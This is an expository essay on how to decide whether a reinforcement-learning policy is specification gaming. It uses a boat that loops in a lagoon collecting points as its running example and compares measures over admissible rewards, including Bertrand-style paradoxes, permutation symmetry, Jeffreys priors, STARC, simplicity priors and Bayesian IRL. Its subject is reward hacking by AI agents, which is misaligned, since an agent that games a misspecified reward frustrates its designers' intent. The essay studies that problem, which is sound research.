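As c rises from 0 to 1, the poor share changes linearly from its value under f₂ to its value under f₁, so it equals t for one value of c. The mixture with that value of c gives the label we wanted. No such label gives a share of exactly 0 or 1, because a positive density gives every interval some weight.

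For the boat, powers of L are enough. The uniform measure on the k-th power of L gives a poor share of

(5ᵏ − 0.05ᵏ) / (20ᵏ − 0.05ᵏ)

for any k other than 0. This approaches 1 when k is a large negative number and 0 when k is a large positive one, and log L fills the gap at k = 0. The verdict changes when k is about 0.45.

A judge could reasonably ignore a label constructed to reach a given share. But the result shows that smoothness alone doesn't rule out any share, so a judge who prefers one label needs another reason for it. The verdict on the boat can also reverse without contrived labels, because it is ordinary to measure the value of points in finishes or the value of finishes in points, and the two choices lead to opposite verdicts.

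### Why "almost all" is safer than "most"

A poor share of exactly 1 is much more stable. A set of values of L has length zero if, for every δ > 0, we can cover it with intervals of total length below δ. On a closed interval, the slope of a smooth label never exceeds some number C, so the label stretches each covering interval by a factor of at most C. The stretched intervals have total length below Cδ, which we can make as small as we like, so the relabelled set also has length zero. If the inverse is smooth, the same argument works in the other direction.

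Two judges who use different smooth labels therefore agree on which sets of rewards have no weight, even if they agree on little else. They also agree on whether a policy is poor under almost all admissible rewards, meaning all except a set with no weight.

Using a measure helps with ties. Suppose a demonstrator knew about the lagoon and still chose to finish, which limits L to the range from 1/20 to 5. Looping is then poor at every value below 5 and ties with the baseline at 5, so it isn't strictly poor under all admissible rewards. But the single tie has no weight under any of the five measures, so they all give a poor share of 1. A tie requires an extra equation to hold, and the rewards that satisfy it have zero volume. Lazzati and Metelli use the same fact in their proofs to drop the rewards that make two policies optimal.

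A share close to 1 can fall below one half when the parameter changes. The rewards under which the looping boat does poorly have a share of 99.2 percent under the uniform measure on 1/L, but 24.8 percent under the uniform measure on L.

The agreement also holds only for measures that have a density. A judge might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the designer values an ordinary run's points at exactly five finishes, perhaps because people like round numbers. The judge's measure then puts probability 0.1 on the tie, so the poor share in the shortened range drops to 0.9.

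### Splitting an interpretation

Lists of interpretations have a similar problem. Suppose the judge has written down three readings of the designer's intent:

- Finishing is what matters and points are a bonus (L = 1/10).
- The two matter equally (L = 1).
- Points matter much more (L = 10).

Looping is poor under two of the three entries. A colleague then says that "much more" is too vague and replaces the last entry with L = 6, L = 10 and L = 15. Looping is now poor under two of five, so the verdict changes from gaming to not gaming, even though nobody has learned anything about the designer. By splitting enough of the entries where looping is poor and enough of those where it isn't, the judge can reach any fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

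The judge could divide the original entry's weight among its three variants, so that each weighs one ninth and the two old entries still weigh one third each. This keeps the poor share at two thirds, but it assumes that the original three entries were the right units and should weigh the same. If the colleague had written the five-entry list first, the same rule would have kept the share at two fifths.

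When a judge samples a list of values from a continuum, the result depends on the scale used to space them. A judge who tries the whole numbers from 1 to 20 finds looping poor at 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 20 percent of the list. A judge who tries the powers of two from 1/16 to 16 finds it poor at seven of the nine values, or 78 percent. These percentages are close to the shares for uniform L and uniform log L respectively, and trying more values would bring them closer.

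### Bertrand's chord and the cube factory

The same difficulty arose much earlier in probability theory, as a problem for the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish between. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, traces the principle to Leibniz in 1678 and describes how eighteenth-century scientists relied on it. Daniel Bernoulli, for example, noted that the orbits of the six known planets all lay within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Treating all angles as equally likely and the planets as independent, he put the probability of this happening by chance at (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million.

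In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. (*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) gives the question in translation and argues that it has a unique solution.) The triangle's sides lie halfway between the centre and the edge, so a chord is longer than a side if its distance d from the centre is less than half the radius. There are three familiar answers:

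- If d is uniform between 0 and the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we fix one end of the chord and the other end is uniform around the circumference, the second end must fall in the middle third, and the probability is 1/3.
- If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the area of the disc, it must fall within a circle of half the radius, and the probability is 1/4.

The chord problem, like the boat example, comes down to choosing a measure on a single interval, because whether the chord is long enough depends only on d, its distance from the center. Choosing the distance directly makes d uniform, choosing the midpoint makes d² uniform, and choosing the endpoints makes the angle arcsin(d/radius) uniform.

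Van Fraassen has a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. If edge length is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. But we could also describe the same cubes by the area of a side, which is at most 4 cm², or by their volume, which is at most 8 cm³. A uniform measure on area gives 1/4, and one on volume gives 1/8. Switching from edge length to area or volume is the same relabeling as replacing L with its square or cube.

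He also discusses two older examples that closely match the other labels. In the example from von Kries, a quantity x goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3. These intervals are equally long, but the matching intervals for 1/x, from 1 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1/3, have lengths 1/2 and 1/6. Here x and 1/x correspond to L and K. The example from von Mises is a mixture of wine and water. When wine makes up 40, 50 and 60 percent of the mixture, the ratio of wine to water is 2/3, 1 and 3/2, so equal steps in the proportion are unequal steps in the ratio. Likewise, the boat's L is a ratio of the two weights, and w is a proportion.

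Van Fraassen argues that problems which differ only in wording should get the same answer. The principle of indifference gives different answers to equivalent descriptions, so it can't be a general rule for choosing probabilities. The same argument applies to the boat. Someone who knows nothing about L can cite that ignorance to justify a uniform measure over L, and someone who knows nothing about K can justify a uniform measure over K in the same way, yet the two disagree about whether the boat is gaming.

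Most commentators have replied that Bertrand's questions are not well posed until we say which quantity is uniform. Van Fraassen agrees that this removes the contradiction but points out that it also gives up the principle, whose purpose was to supply that missing information. A judge who asks the designer which parameter to treat as uniform is in the same position, because that amounts to asking for the measure. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz describes the difficulty as explaining which similarities between propositions justify giving them equal prior probability.

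None of this makes probability inconsistent. Cufaro Petroni (2018), in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain*, blames Bertrand's paradox on careless use of the phrase "at random". Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, define a property they call labelling invariance and interpret the paradox as a proof that it fails. So for the boat, the poor share is well defined once someone specifies m, but the admissible set doesn't determine m.

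In the chord problem, unlike the boat example, we may know which measure to use if we know the physical procedure that produces the chord. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* associates the answers with different procedures, such as throwing a long straight stick onto the plane, tossing two pebbles onto the circumference or dropping one pebble inside the disc. For the stick, only one measure on straight lines, up to a constant factor, stays the same when we shift or rotate the plane.

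We can also check the answer by experiment. Van Fraassen gives the example of Buffon's needle, in which a needle falls on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's angle is uniformly distributed, the needle touches a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. If the distance between its ends, measured across the lines, is uniformly distributed instead, the probability is 1/4. People have dropped needles many times, and the results agree very well with 1/π.

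Nobody can do this for the designer's values. No machine produces designers' rates of exchange between finishes and points the way the factory produces cubes, so there is no long run of trials in which to count how often L is below 5. Preferences also have no obvious counterpart to shifting and rotating the plane, the kind of symmetry that some writers hope can pick out a measure without such trials.

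Another of Bertrand's puzzles shows that even a measure on a large set may not determine how to weigh a thin part of it. Bertrand asked for the probability that two points chosen at random on a sphere are less than 10 arcminutes apart. Comparing areas gives about 2 in a million. Taking the great circle through both points as given, and spreading the second point evenly along it, gives 1 in 1,080. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Bertrand thought both answers valid and the question ill-posed, whereas the mathematician Émile Borel thought Bertrand was mistaken. A narrow band around the great circle, bounded by two neighbouring great circles through the first point, is wider 90 degrees away from that point than close to it. Points spread evenly over the sphere are therefore not spread evenly along the circle, if we treat the circle as the limit of such bands.

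A judge can face this problem when a demonstration narrows the admissible set. In the two models of Lazzati and Metelli that allow for mistakes, knowing the exact action probabilities leaves only one free number per state, so the feasible rewards have zero volume among all reward functions. A uniform measure on the full space gives this set no weight and doesn't determine how to divide weight within it. Lazzati and Metelli measure the set by its lower-dimensional volume, which is another choice of measure.

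### Most rewards and the average reward

A judge could ask whether a policy's average return is lower than the baseline's, instead of whether the policy is poor under most admissible rewards, and the two tests can give different verdicts. Suppose there are three equally weighted candidates, L = 1, L = 2 and L = 15. Looping is poor under the first two. But the average of L is 6, so looping earns 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 on average and the baseline earns 1 + 6 = 7. Looping has the higher average return because its gain at L = 15 is larger than its two losses together.

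An average can always be computed from a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a judge who wants to minimize average regret over the feasible set, with any weights. The best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on which policy the judge is evaluating, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is the policy's average return. Return is linear in the reward. We can therefore average the rewards first and compute one return:

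average over m of J(p, R) = J(p, R̄), where R̄ is the mean reward under m

(The formula in their proposition omits the reward from the integral, but the centroid formula that follows includes it.) Averaging over infinitely many rewards thus brings the judge back to the definition with one true reward, except that this reward is a mean that depends implicitly on the choice of measure.

With L uniform from 1/20 to 20, the mean reward is finish + 10.025 × points. Looping earns 12.03 under this reward and the baseline earns 11.03, so looping does better on average. Its poor share is 24.8 percent, and it does not count as gaming under either test.

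Dividing each reward by its own L gives finish/L + points. This changes neither how policies rank under each admissible reward nor the weight each reward gets. But the mean of 1/L under the uniform measure on L is log(400)/19.95, or about 0.30. The baseline now averages 1.30, higher than looping's 1.20.

| Scale of each reward (L uniform throughout) | Baseline average | Looping average | Poor share |
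|---|---|---|---|
| A finish is worth 1 | 11.03 | 12.03 | 24.8% |
| The two weights add up to 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 24.8% |
| An ordinary run's points are worth 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 24.8% |

The poor share is the same in every row because the comparison with the baseline doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The average changes because dividing by L shrinks the rewards that give points the most weight, and looping wins by the largest margins under those rewards.

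In an average, changing the scale has the same effect as changing the measure. Multiplying each reward R by a positive number c(R) has the same effect as giving R c(R) times its old weight. Here c is 1/L, so the uniform density on L becomes a density proportional to 1/L, which is uniform in log L. If a finish is still worth 1, the averages under that measure are 4.33 for the baseline and 4.00 for looping, which have the same ratio as 1.30 and 1.20.

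A judge who averages therefore has to defend a scale as well as a measure. This is reasonable when the admissible rewards share a natural unit, such as money lost per race, but the rewards in the boat example have no such unit. Setting a finish at 1 assumes that a finish is worth the same under every admissible reward, and dividing by L assumes that an ordinary run's points are too, but the designer has said only that both count for something.

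## Whether symmetry, behaviour or simplicity picks out one measure

A judge who wants a single poor share needs a reason to prefer one measure on the admissible rewards. The physicist Edwin Jaynes offered one kind of reason in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), where he argued that Bertrand's chord question has a definite answer. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so Jaynes concluded that the answer can't depend on them. For example, if straws fall across a circle on a floor, the distribution of chords must stay the same when the circle is slightly smaller or shifted.

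Rotating the circle must not change the probabilities, so only the chord's distance from the centre matters. Shrinking the circle must not change them either, so the probability of a distance below a fraction x of the radius has the form x^q for some positive q. A chord longer than the triangle's side then has probability (1/2)^q. This rules out choosing the endpoints uniformly, but leaves 1/2 (q = 1), 1/4 (q = 2) and infinitely many other answers. Shifting the circle leaves the probabilities unchanged only if q = 1, so Jaynes's answer is 1/2. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the results of 128 successful tosses agreed closely with this answer.

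Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that the symmetry requirement doesn't resolve the paradox and that the paradox still refutes the principle. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that all three of Bertrand's answers satisfy the requirements of rotation, scale and position if we apply them to different procedures for producing the chord. On this account, Jaynes found the right measure for thrown straws, but the result depends largely on the choice of that procedure.

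For the boat, changing the unit in which we count points is the nearest counterpart to resizing the circle. If the designer's intent includes no unit, the judge might ask for a measure that keeps its form when L is multiplied by a constant. The density of such a measure must be proportional to 1/L, which makes log L uniform and gives a poor share of 76.9 percent.

This is the best argument for any of the uniform measures, but it has two weaknesses. The total weight over all positive L is infinite, so the result depends on where the judge cuts off the range. Raising the upper limit from 20 to 1,000 lowers the poor share to 46.5 percent. The judge also isn't equally ignorant about every unit. An ordinary run hits many targets, so someone who thinks a run's points are worth about one finish can't think the same about a single target.

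### Counting permutations

A different symmetry comes from shuffling rewards among states. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They note that the answer seems to depend on the prior, since one concentrated on a single reward function can make either of two actions certain to be optimal. To avoid this, they compare each reward function only with its own permutations.

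A permutation gives each state the reward that another state had before. The orbit of a reward is the set of all its permutations. A claim holds for most rewards, in their sense, if every orbit contains at least as many members that satisfy it strictly as members that satisfy the opposite strictly. (Their definition also covers orbits of probability distributions over rewards.)

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and that these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. The ratio is the same for any three different numbers, so it doesn't depend on whether 10, 5 and 0 are likelier values than 3, 2 and 1. Any measure that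 gives equal weight to the members of each orbit supports the claim, however it divides weight between orbits.

Treating all members of an orbit equally is still a choice. Turner and colleagues state in a footnote that they define "most" by a counting measure on each orbit, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

In Pac-Man, survival wins because it leaves two outcomes available and death leaves one, but judging specification gaming means comparing two fixed policies. If all reward functions are allowed, permutations can never show that one fixed policy is worse than another under more than half of every orbit. Suppose looping loses to the baseline under more than half of the orbit of R. Reversing the sign of every reward in that orbit gives the orbit of −R, where looping wins every comparison it lost before.

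For example, suppose the looping boat spends all its time in the lagoon and the baseline boat splits its time equally between two stretches of the course. There are three ways to place a reward of 1 on one of these three places, and looping is poor under two of them. There are also three ways to place a penalty of 1, but looping is poor under only one of them.

The judge could correctly respond that no designer wants −R, but this gives up the symmetry. Our knowledge of a designer's intent is mostly about which states matter, and a permutation discards it. If we swap the reward for crossing the finish line with the reward for a patch of open water, the result gives no reward for finishing, so it isn't admissible. The admissible set will therefore rarely be closed under permutation, which would require it to contain every permutation of each of its members.

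For a restricted set of rewards, Turner and Tadepalli's definition counts only the permutations that stay inside the set. Their main theorem gives a ratio of n to 1 in favour of the second outcome when each reward that favours the first has n permuted versions that favour the second, all distinct and all in the set. In the Pac-Man case n is 2. But an admissible set may contain only one or two members of each orbit. The count then compares each reward with at most one other, and the share of rewards under which performance is poor depends on the weights given to the separate orbits, which the method was designed to avoid.

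This problem matters less for the original purpose. Turner and colleagues want to know what an arbitrary reward would encourage when there is no prior information about it, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Someone judging specification gaming starts with this kind of information about what the designer was trying to do.

### Swapping finishes and points

Permutations can act on the weights of a few features instead of on states. Turner and Tadepalli do this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, and a permutation shuffles the four amounts.

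The boat's reward has two weights, so there is only one way to swap them. The swap turns finish + L × points into L × finish + points. Dividing by L, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, gives finish + (1/L) × points. The swap therefore replaces L with 1/L, and any L between 1/20 and 20 stays in that range.

The swap pairs each L above 1 with 1/L. Looping is poor under both rewards when L is between 1 and 5, and only under 1/L when L is 5 or more. A symmetric measure gives the rewards from 5 to 20 the same weight as those from 1/20 to 1/5, so neither group can have more than half the total weight. The poor share is therefore at least 50 percent under every symmetric measure. The uniform measures on log L, w and arctan L are all symmetric, and give poor shares of 76.9, 86.8 and 90.0 percent. The uniform measures on L and on 1/L are mirror images of each other, so an even mixture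 of the two is also symmetric, and it gives 62.0 percent.

This improves on picking a label because it covers a large family of measures at once. The argument also works for margins other than 20 percent, as long as the looping boat collects less than double the baseline's points.

However, the swap depends on treating one finish and one ordinary run's points as interchangeable units. Suppose the judge counts points in tenths of an ordinary run's total. The weight on each unit is then L/10, and swapping the two weights exchanges L with 100/L. Some swaps now lead outside the admissible range, since L = 1 would swap with L = 100. Pairs stay inside the range only when both values of L are between 5 and 20, and looping is poor under none of those rewards. The rewards with L below 5 have no admissible partners, so the symmetry doesn't limit how much weight the measure gives them, and the share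 of rewards under which looping is poor can be anything from 0 to 1.

Keys and swords have an obvious common unit, one item, although it isn't clear why a designer should be as likely to value a key above a sword as the reverse. Finishes and points have no common unit. The bound of 50 percent needs a claim about designers, that they are as likely to value a finish at L ordinary runs' points as to value an ordinary run's points at L finishes. Someone could defend that claim.

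### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys's *An Invariant Form for the Prior Probability in Estimation Problems* (1946) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the label. It requires a statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the parameter L. The Fisher information I(L) measures how strongly these probabilities respond to a small change in L. This measure, the Jeffreys prior, has a density proportional to √I(L).

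If we relabel L as u, the information becomes I(L) × (dL/du)². Its square root becomes √I(L) × |dL/du|, which is how a density changes under relabelling. A judge who works in L and one who works in 1/L therefore get the same measure and the same poor share.

For the boat, a simple model is a single choice by the designer between looping and the baseline. Let D be the return of looping minus the return of the baseline, and let the designer choose looping with probability

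p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/t))

The number t sets how noisy the designer's choices are, from nearly always picking the option with the higher return when t is small to picking almost at random when t is large. The Fisher information about L from one choice is (dp/dL)² / (p(1 − p)). Its square root is the slope of 2 arcsin √p with respect to L, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform in the angle arcsin √p.

With t = 1 and rewards written as finish + L × points, D is 0.2 × L − 1. It rises from −0.99 at L = 1/20 to 0 at L = 5 and 3 at L = 20. Dividing each reward by 1 + L, so that its two weights add up to 1, also divides D by 1 + L.

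| Form of the reward | p at L = 1/20 | p at L = 5 | p at L = 20 | Poor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish + L × points | 0.271 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 29.6% |
| The same, divided by 1 + L | 0.280 | 0.5 | 0.536 | 86.4% |

In the first row, the values of arcsin √p are 0.547, 0.785 and 1.351, so the poor share is 0.238/0.804. In the second row, the values are 0.558, 0.785 and 0.821, so the share is 0.227/0.263.

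Dividing by 1 + L is more than a relabelling because it changes how likely the designer is to make a mistake, although it doesn't change how any reward ranks the two policies. At L = 20 the difference in return falls from 3 to 1/7 while the noise stays at 1, so a designer who almost always chose looping becomes nearly undecided. The scale of each reward matters again because the amount of noise in the model is fixed.

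The amount of noise matters too.

| Noise t | finish + L × points | Divided by 1 + L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 86.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 70.2% |

When the noise is large, p is almost a straight-line function of D, and the prior is nearly uniform in L in the first column and in w = 1/(1 + L) in the second. As the noise approaches zero, both columns approach 50 percent, because looping is poor exactly when p is below one half, and the prior is uniform in an angle whose midpoint is at p = 1/2. Once p covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1, each side of that midpoint gets half the weight. This would happen whether the boundary were at L = 5, 4 or 10, so in this limit the poor share contains no information about the boat.

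The prior also depends on which choice the judge has in mind. Suppose the designer must instead choose between a finish without points and one unit of points without a finish. The rewards are again finish + L × points with t = 1, but D is now L − 1. The Jeffreys prior then gives looping a poor share of 86.7 percent, compared with 29.6 percent when the choice was between looping and the baseline. The two priors describe the same designer and the same rewards, and differ only in the choice we imagine offering the designer. That dependence is acceptable if the prior is used to analyse a particular experiment, but it is odd in a measure of how much of the designer's possible intent the boat frustrates.

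### Giving every policy equal weight

The judge could be neutral about behaviour instead of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli object to the uniform measure on the reward cube because it is not neutral about behaviour. In their two-state example with four deterministic policies, the policy that stays in the first state and takes action 1 in the second is optimal under only a sixth of the rewards when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

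The imbalance comes from discounting. Place the four rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect the shares. Staying is optimal if its reward is at least

(1 − γ) × (reward for moving) + γ × (higher reward in the second state)

The average of the first reward is 1/2, and the average of the higher of two is 2/3. The whole expression therefore averages 1/2 + γ/6, and staying is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6. The two actions in the second state split this probability equally, so each staying policy is optimal with probability 1/4 − γ/12. At γ = 0, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal. Each staying policy's probability falls to 17.5 percent at γ = 0.9 and approaches one sixth as γ approaches 1.

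Lazzati and Metelli correct the imbalance by changing the region over which the measure is uniform. They describe each reward by the values V of the states under the best policy and by the losses A from taking other actions. For the rewards that make a given policy optimal, the map from V and A to the reward is linear and multiplies volumes by a determinant that depends on the policy. In the example, the determinant is (1 − γ)² for staying and 1 − γ for moving. At γ = 0.9 these are 0.01 and 0.1, so equal boxes of V and A would give the moving policies ten times as much volume.

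Their method stretches the box of V to cancel the determinant. With S states, it multiplies each side of the box by

k = |determinant|^(−1/S)

S is 2 in the example, so k is 10 for the staying policies and about 3.16 for the moving ones. Stretching both sides by k multiplies the area by 100 for the staying policies and by 10 for the moving ones. The areas are now equal, since 100 × 0.01 and 10 × 0.1 are both 1. The general proof is the same calculation with more states, and it holds for any choice of the two bounds on V and A.

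The resulting prior is called unbiased, meaning that each deterministic policy is optimal under the same volume of rewards. For the two models in which demonstrators make mistakes, separate priors treat equally all stochastic policies that give every action at least some minimum probability.

This criterion is clear, and it does determine the relative size of the regions. But if looping and the baseline are the only two policies, each must be optimal under half of the rewards, so the poor share is always 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent if the boat sank at the start instead of looping. With more policies the shares need not be 50 percent, but giving every policy an equal chance of being the best is still a strange starting point for deciding whether one policy is worse than another.

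The prior also depends on the environment. If staying failed half the time and the agent slipped into the second state, the determinant for the staying policies would rise from 0.01 to 0.055, and the region of rewards would change shape even though the designer's wishes had not changed. Lazzati and Metelli concede that using different priors for different environments may seem odd, but answer that they don't assume the expert's reward comes from this distribution. They use it as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy that is neither too optimistic nor too cautious. A judge who reads the poor share as a statement about the designer can't give that answer.

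Lazzati and Metelli use another pair of two-state environments to show that a prior that is balanced in one environment can be unbalanced in another. In the original environment, both actions in the first state leave the agent there. In the new one, the second action moves it to the second state permanently. Let x and y be the rewards for the first and second actions in the first state, and z the reward in the second state. In the new environment with γ near 1, the first action is optimal if x is at least z, and the second is optimal if z is at least x.

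The balanced prior splits into two equal parts. Where x is higher than y, x and z are uniform over the same interval, so each is the larger half the time. Where y is higher, x lies below y by a random amount, so x is usually smaller than z. With the bounds on V and A both set to 1, x is at least z in 7/24 of this second part. The first action is therefore optimal under 19/48 of the rewards, or about 40 percent, and the second under about 60 percent. A very small bound on A brings the split close to 50–50, and a very large one close to 25–75. The bound on A does not affect the balance in the original environment, so requiring balance does not determine what the bound should be.

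Lazzati and Metelli prove that the cube gives all deterministic policies the same average volume if the environment's transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random. The proof pairs each environment with another in which two policies have exchanged roles. A judge who didn't yet know the environment could therefore defend the uniform cube on grounds of neutrality, even though the same grounds count against it once the environment is known.

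### Standardizing the rewards

Some differences between reward functions do not affect behaviour, and a judge may want to remove them before choosing a measure. *STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, gives a general way to do so. STARC (standardized reward comparison) is designed to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

The method compares two rewards in three steps. It first strips each reward of terms such as V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], which add the same amount to every policy's return. It then divides what is left by its norm, a measure of a vector's size, so that multiplying a reward by ten has no effect. Finally, it measures the distance between the two results, which is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

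The first two steps help the judge by merging duplicates, so nobody can give an interpretation extra weight by listing it at ten different scales. They also turn an unbounded set of rewards into a bounded one, on which a uniform measure can exist. Standardizing never changes which rewards make a policy poor.

The judge must still choose a norm. Each admissible reward in the boat example is a pair of weights, 1 for finishing and L for points. Dividing each pair by its norm moves it onto the curve of pairs of size 1, and the judge can spread the measure evenly along that curve. If the norm is the sum of the weights, the curve is a straight segment. Euclidean length gives an arc of a circle, and the larger weight gives two sides of a square.

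| Norm | Points counted in ordinary runs | Points counted in tenths of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 86.8% | 49.6% |
| Euclidean length | 90.0% | 41.6% |
| Larger weight | 92.1% | 33.1% |

Looping counts as gaming under all three norms in the first column, where the shares are those found earlier for the triangle, the quarter disc and the square, but under none of them in the second. The second column has the same rewards, but its second weight is L/10 instead of L, so that weight has less influence on the norms.

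Working with individual states and actions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an ordinary run collects its points from 100 targets, each worth a hundredth of the total, and finishing gives its reward at a single step. Before the first STARC step, the Euclidean length of this reward is √(1 + L²/100), the norm from the second column. With one large target instead of 100 small ones, it would be √(1 + L²), the norm from the first column. The number of targets would then affect how we weigh the designer's possible intentions, even if an ordinary run's total stayed the same.

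### Simplicity

Unlike any of these proposals, a simplicity prior gives more weight to reasonable goals than to bizarre ones of the same size. It fixes a programming language and defines the complexity K(R) of a reward function R as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Each reward function gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(R)), so every extra bit halves the weight. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the values 2^(−K(R)) add up to at most 1 and can be rescaled to sum to 1.

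This prior avoids the problem that infinite sets cause for equal weighting, because it doesn't weight all rewards equally. There are only countably many programs, so it puts all its weight on a countable set of rewards and none on the rest of the continuum. Values such as L = 1 and L = 10 receive far more weight than a typical number with a thousand unpatterned digits.

The result may depend on the language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages, meaning languages in which we can write any program, there is a constant c such that the complexity of any object differs by at most c bits between them. To prove this, we write a translator from each language to the other and put it in front of the program, so c is the length of the longer translator.

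This is very helpful for long sequences of data, where a fixed number of bits eventually matters little. It constrains a poor share much less. A difference of c bits changes a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. Switching languages could multiply the weight of the poor rewards by nearly 2^(−c) and that of the others by nearly 2^c, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). Even for a remarkably short translator, with c = 10, this factor is about a million, so a poor share of 99 percent could fall to about 0.01 percent without violating the theorem.

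We can build a universal language that gives nearly all the weight to any one admissible reward we choose, as long as that reward has a finite description. We make the single digit 0 a complete program for the chosen reward, and put a prefix of ten 1s before every program of an ordinary universal language. The new language is still universal, and its complexities exceed the old ones by at most ten bits. Before rescaling, the chosen reward has a weight of one half, and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. After rescaling, the chosen reward has over 99.8 percent of the total. Under this prior, looping is almost certainly gaming if it does poorly under the chosen reward, but almost certainly innocent if the judge chose L = 10.

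Leike and Hutter (2015) use constructions of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior over all computable environments. In one result, they take an arbitrary computable policy and choose a language that gives a short description to an environment where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have led to zero reward.

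They also examine a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's return over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. The judge wants to do something similar with rewards. They prove that for any computable policy there is a universal language under which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum, and conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

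Using an ordinary language such as Python or English, instead of a contrived one, plausibly avoids the wild cases, since no ordinary language has a one-letter word for an arbitrary reward. But ordinary languages still disagree about moderate cases. In the boat game's own code, the score may be a single existing variable, while "finish ahead of the others" takes several lines. In English, "finish ahead of the others" is as short as "collect as many points as you can". A difference of two or three bits between interpretations is enough to lower the poor share from 60 percent to below half.

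Simplicity may also favour the wrong goals. Designers write simple rewards because they are easy to write, and specification gaming often occurs because the simple version left out something that mattered. For example, the height of a Lego brick's bottom face has a shorter description than a properly stacked brick. A simplicity prior on what the designer wanted would then give extra weight to goals that resemble the stated reward, and the suspect policy does well under these goals. The judge could reduce this effect by choosing a language in which the designer's concerns have short descriptions, but would have to know those concerns to do so.

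## Weighting rewards by evidence about the designer

The measures considered so far come from labels, symmetries, policies and programming languages, and none of them uses what the judge knows about this particular designer. A Bayesian would say that this is the mistake. If the poor share is supposed to tell us how much of what the designer may want the looping boat frustrates, the weights should come from what the designer has done and written. The judge starts with a rough prior and updates it by Bayes' rule:

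new weight of R ∝ old weight of R × probability of the evidence if R is the true reward

The last factor is the likelihood, and the new weights form the posterior. The judge still needs a prior, but may hope that enough evidence will make the prior's shape unimportant.

### Learning from choices

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to demonstrations. The feasible set sorts rewards into those that explain the demonstrations and those that don't, whereas the Bayesian method weights them by how well they explain them. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the common form of the likelihood. For each demonstrated action a in state s, it multiplies in a factor of

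e^(c Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(c Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the best return obtainable under R after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. c measures confidence in the demonstrator and is the inverse of the noise t in the calculation of the Jeffreys prior.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give the posterior for any prior measure on rewards. The posterior weight of a set B of rewards is the integral of the likelihood over B with respect to the prior, divided by the same integral over all rewards. If B is the set of rewards under which a policy is poor, B's posterior weight is the policy's poor share.

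*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers usually can't calculate this posterior exactly, so they sample from it. One of the procedures that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe draws a candidate reward from the prior, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, and computes how probable the demonstrations would be from such an agent. If the demonstrations are more probable under the candidate than under the current reward, the sampler moves to the candidate. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the demonstrations' probability under the candidate divided by their probability under the current reward. In the long run, the fraction of steps the sampler spends on poor rewards approaches the poor share.

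The boat example does not need a sampler. With rewards written as finish + L × points and c = 1, a designer who has seen both the looping run and the ordinary run picks the ordinary one with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2L − 1)). This probability falls from 0.73 at L = 1/20 to 0.05 at L = 20. Multiplying the prior density by this probability once for each independent choice gives the following poor shares.

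| Times the designer picks the ordinary run | Prior uniform in L | Prior uniform in log L | Prior uniform in 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 76.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 89.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

After five choices, judges who began with opposite verdicts agree that looping is gaming. This is the best case for the Bayesian reply, which works here because the evidence bears directly on whether L is below 5.

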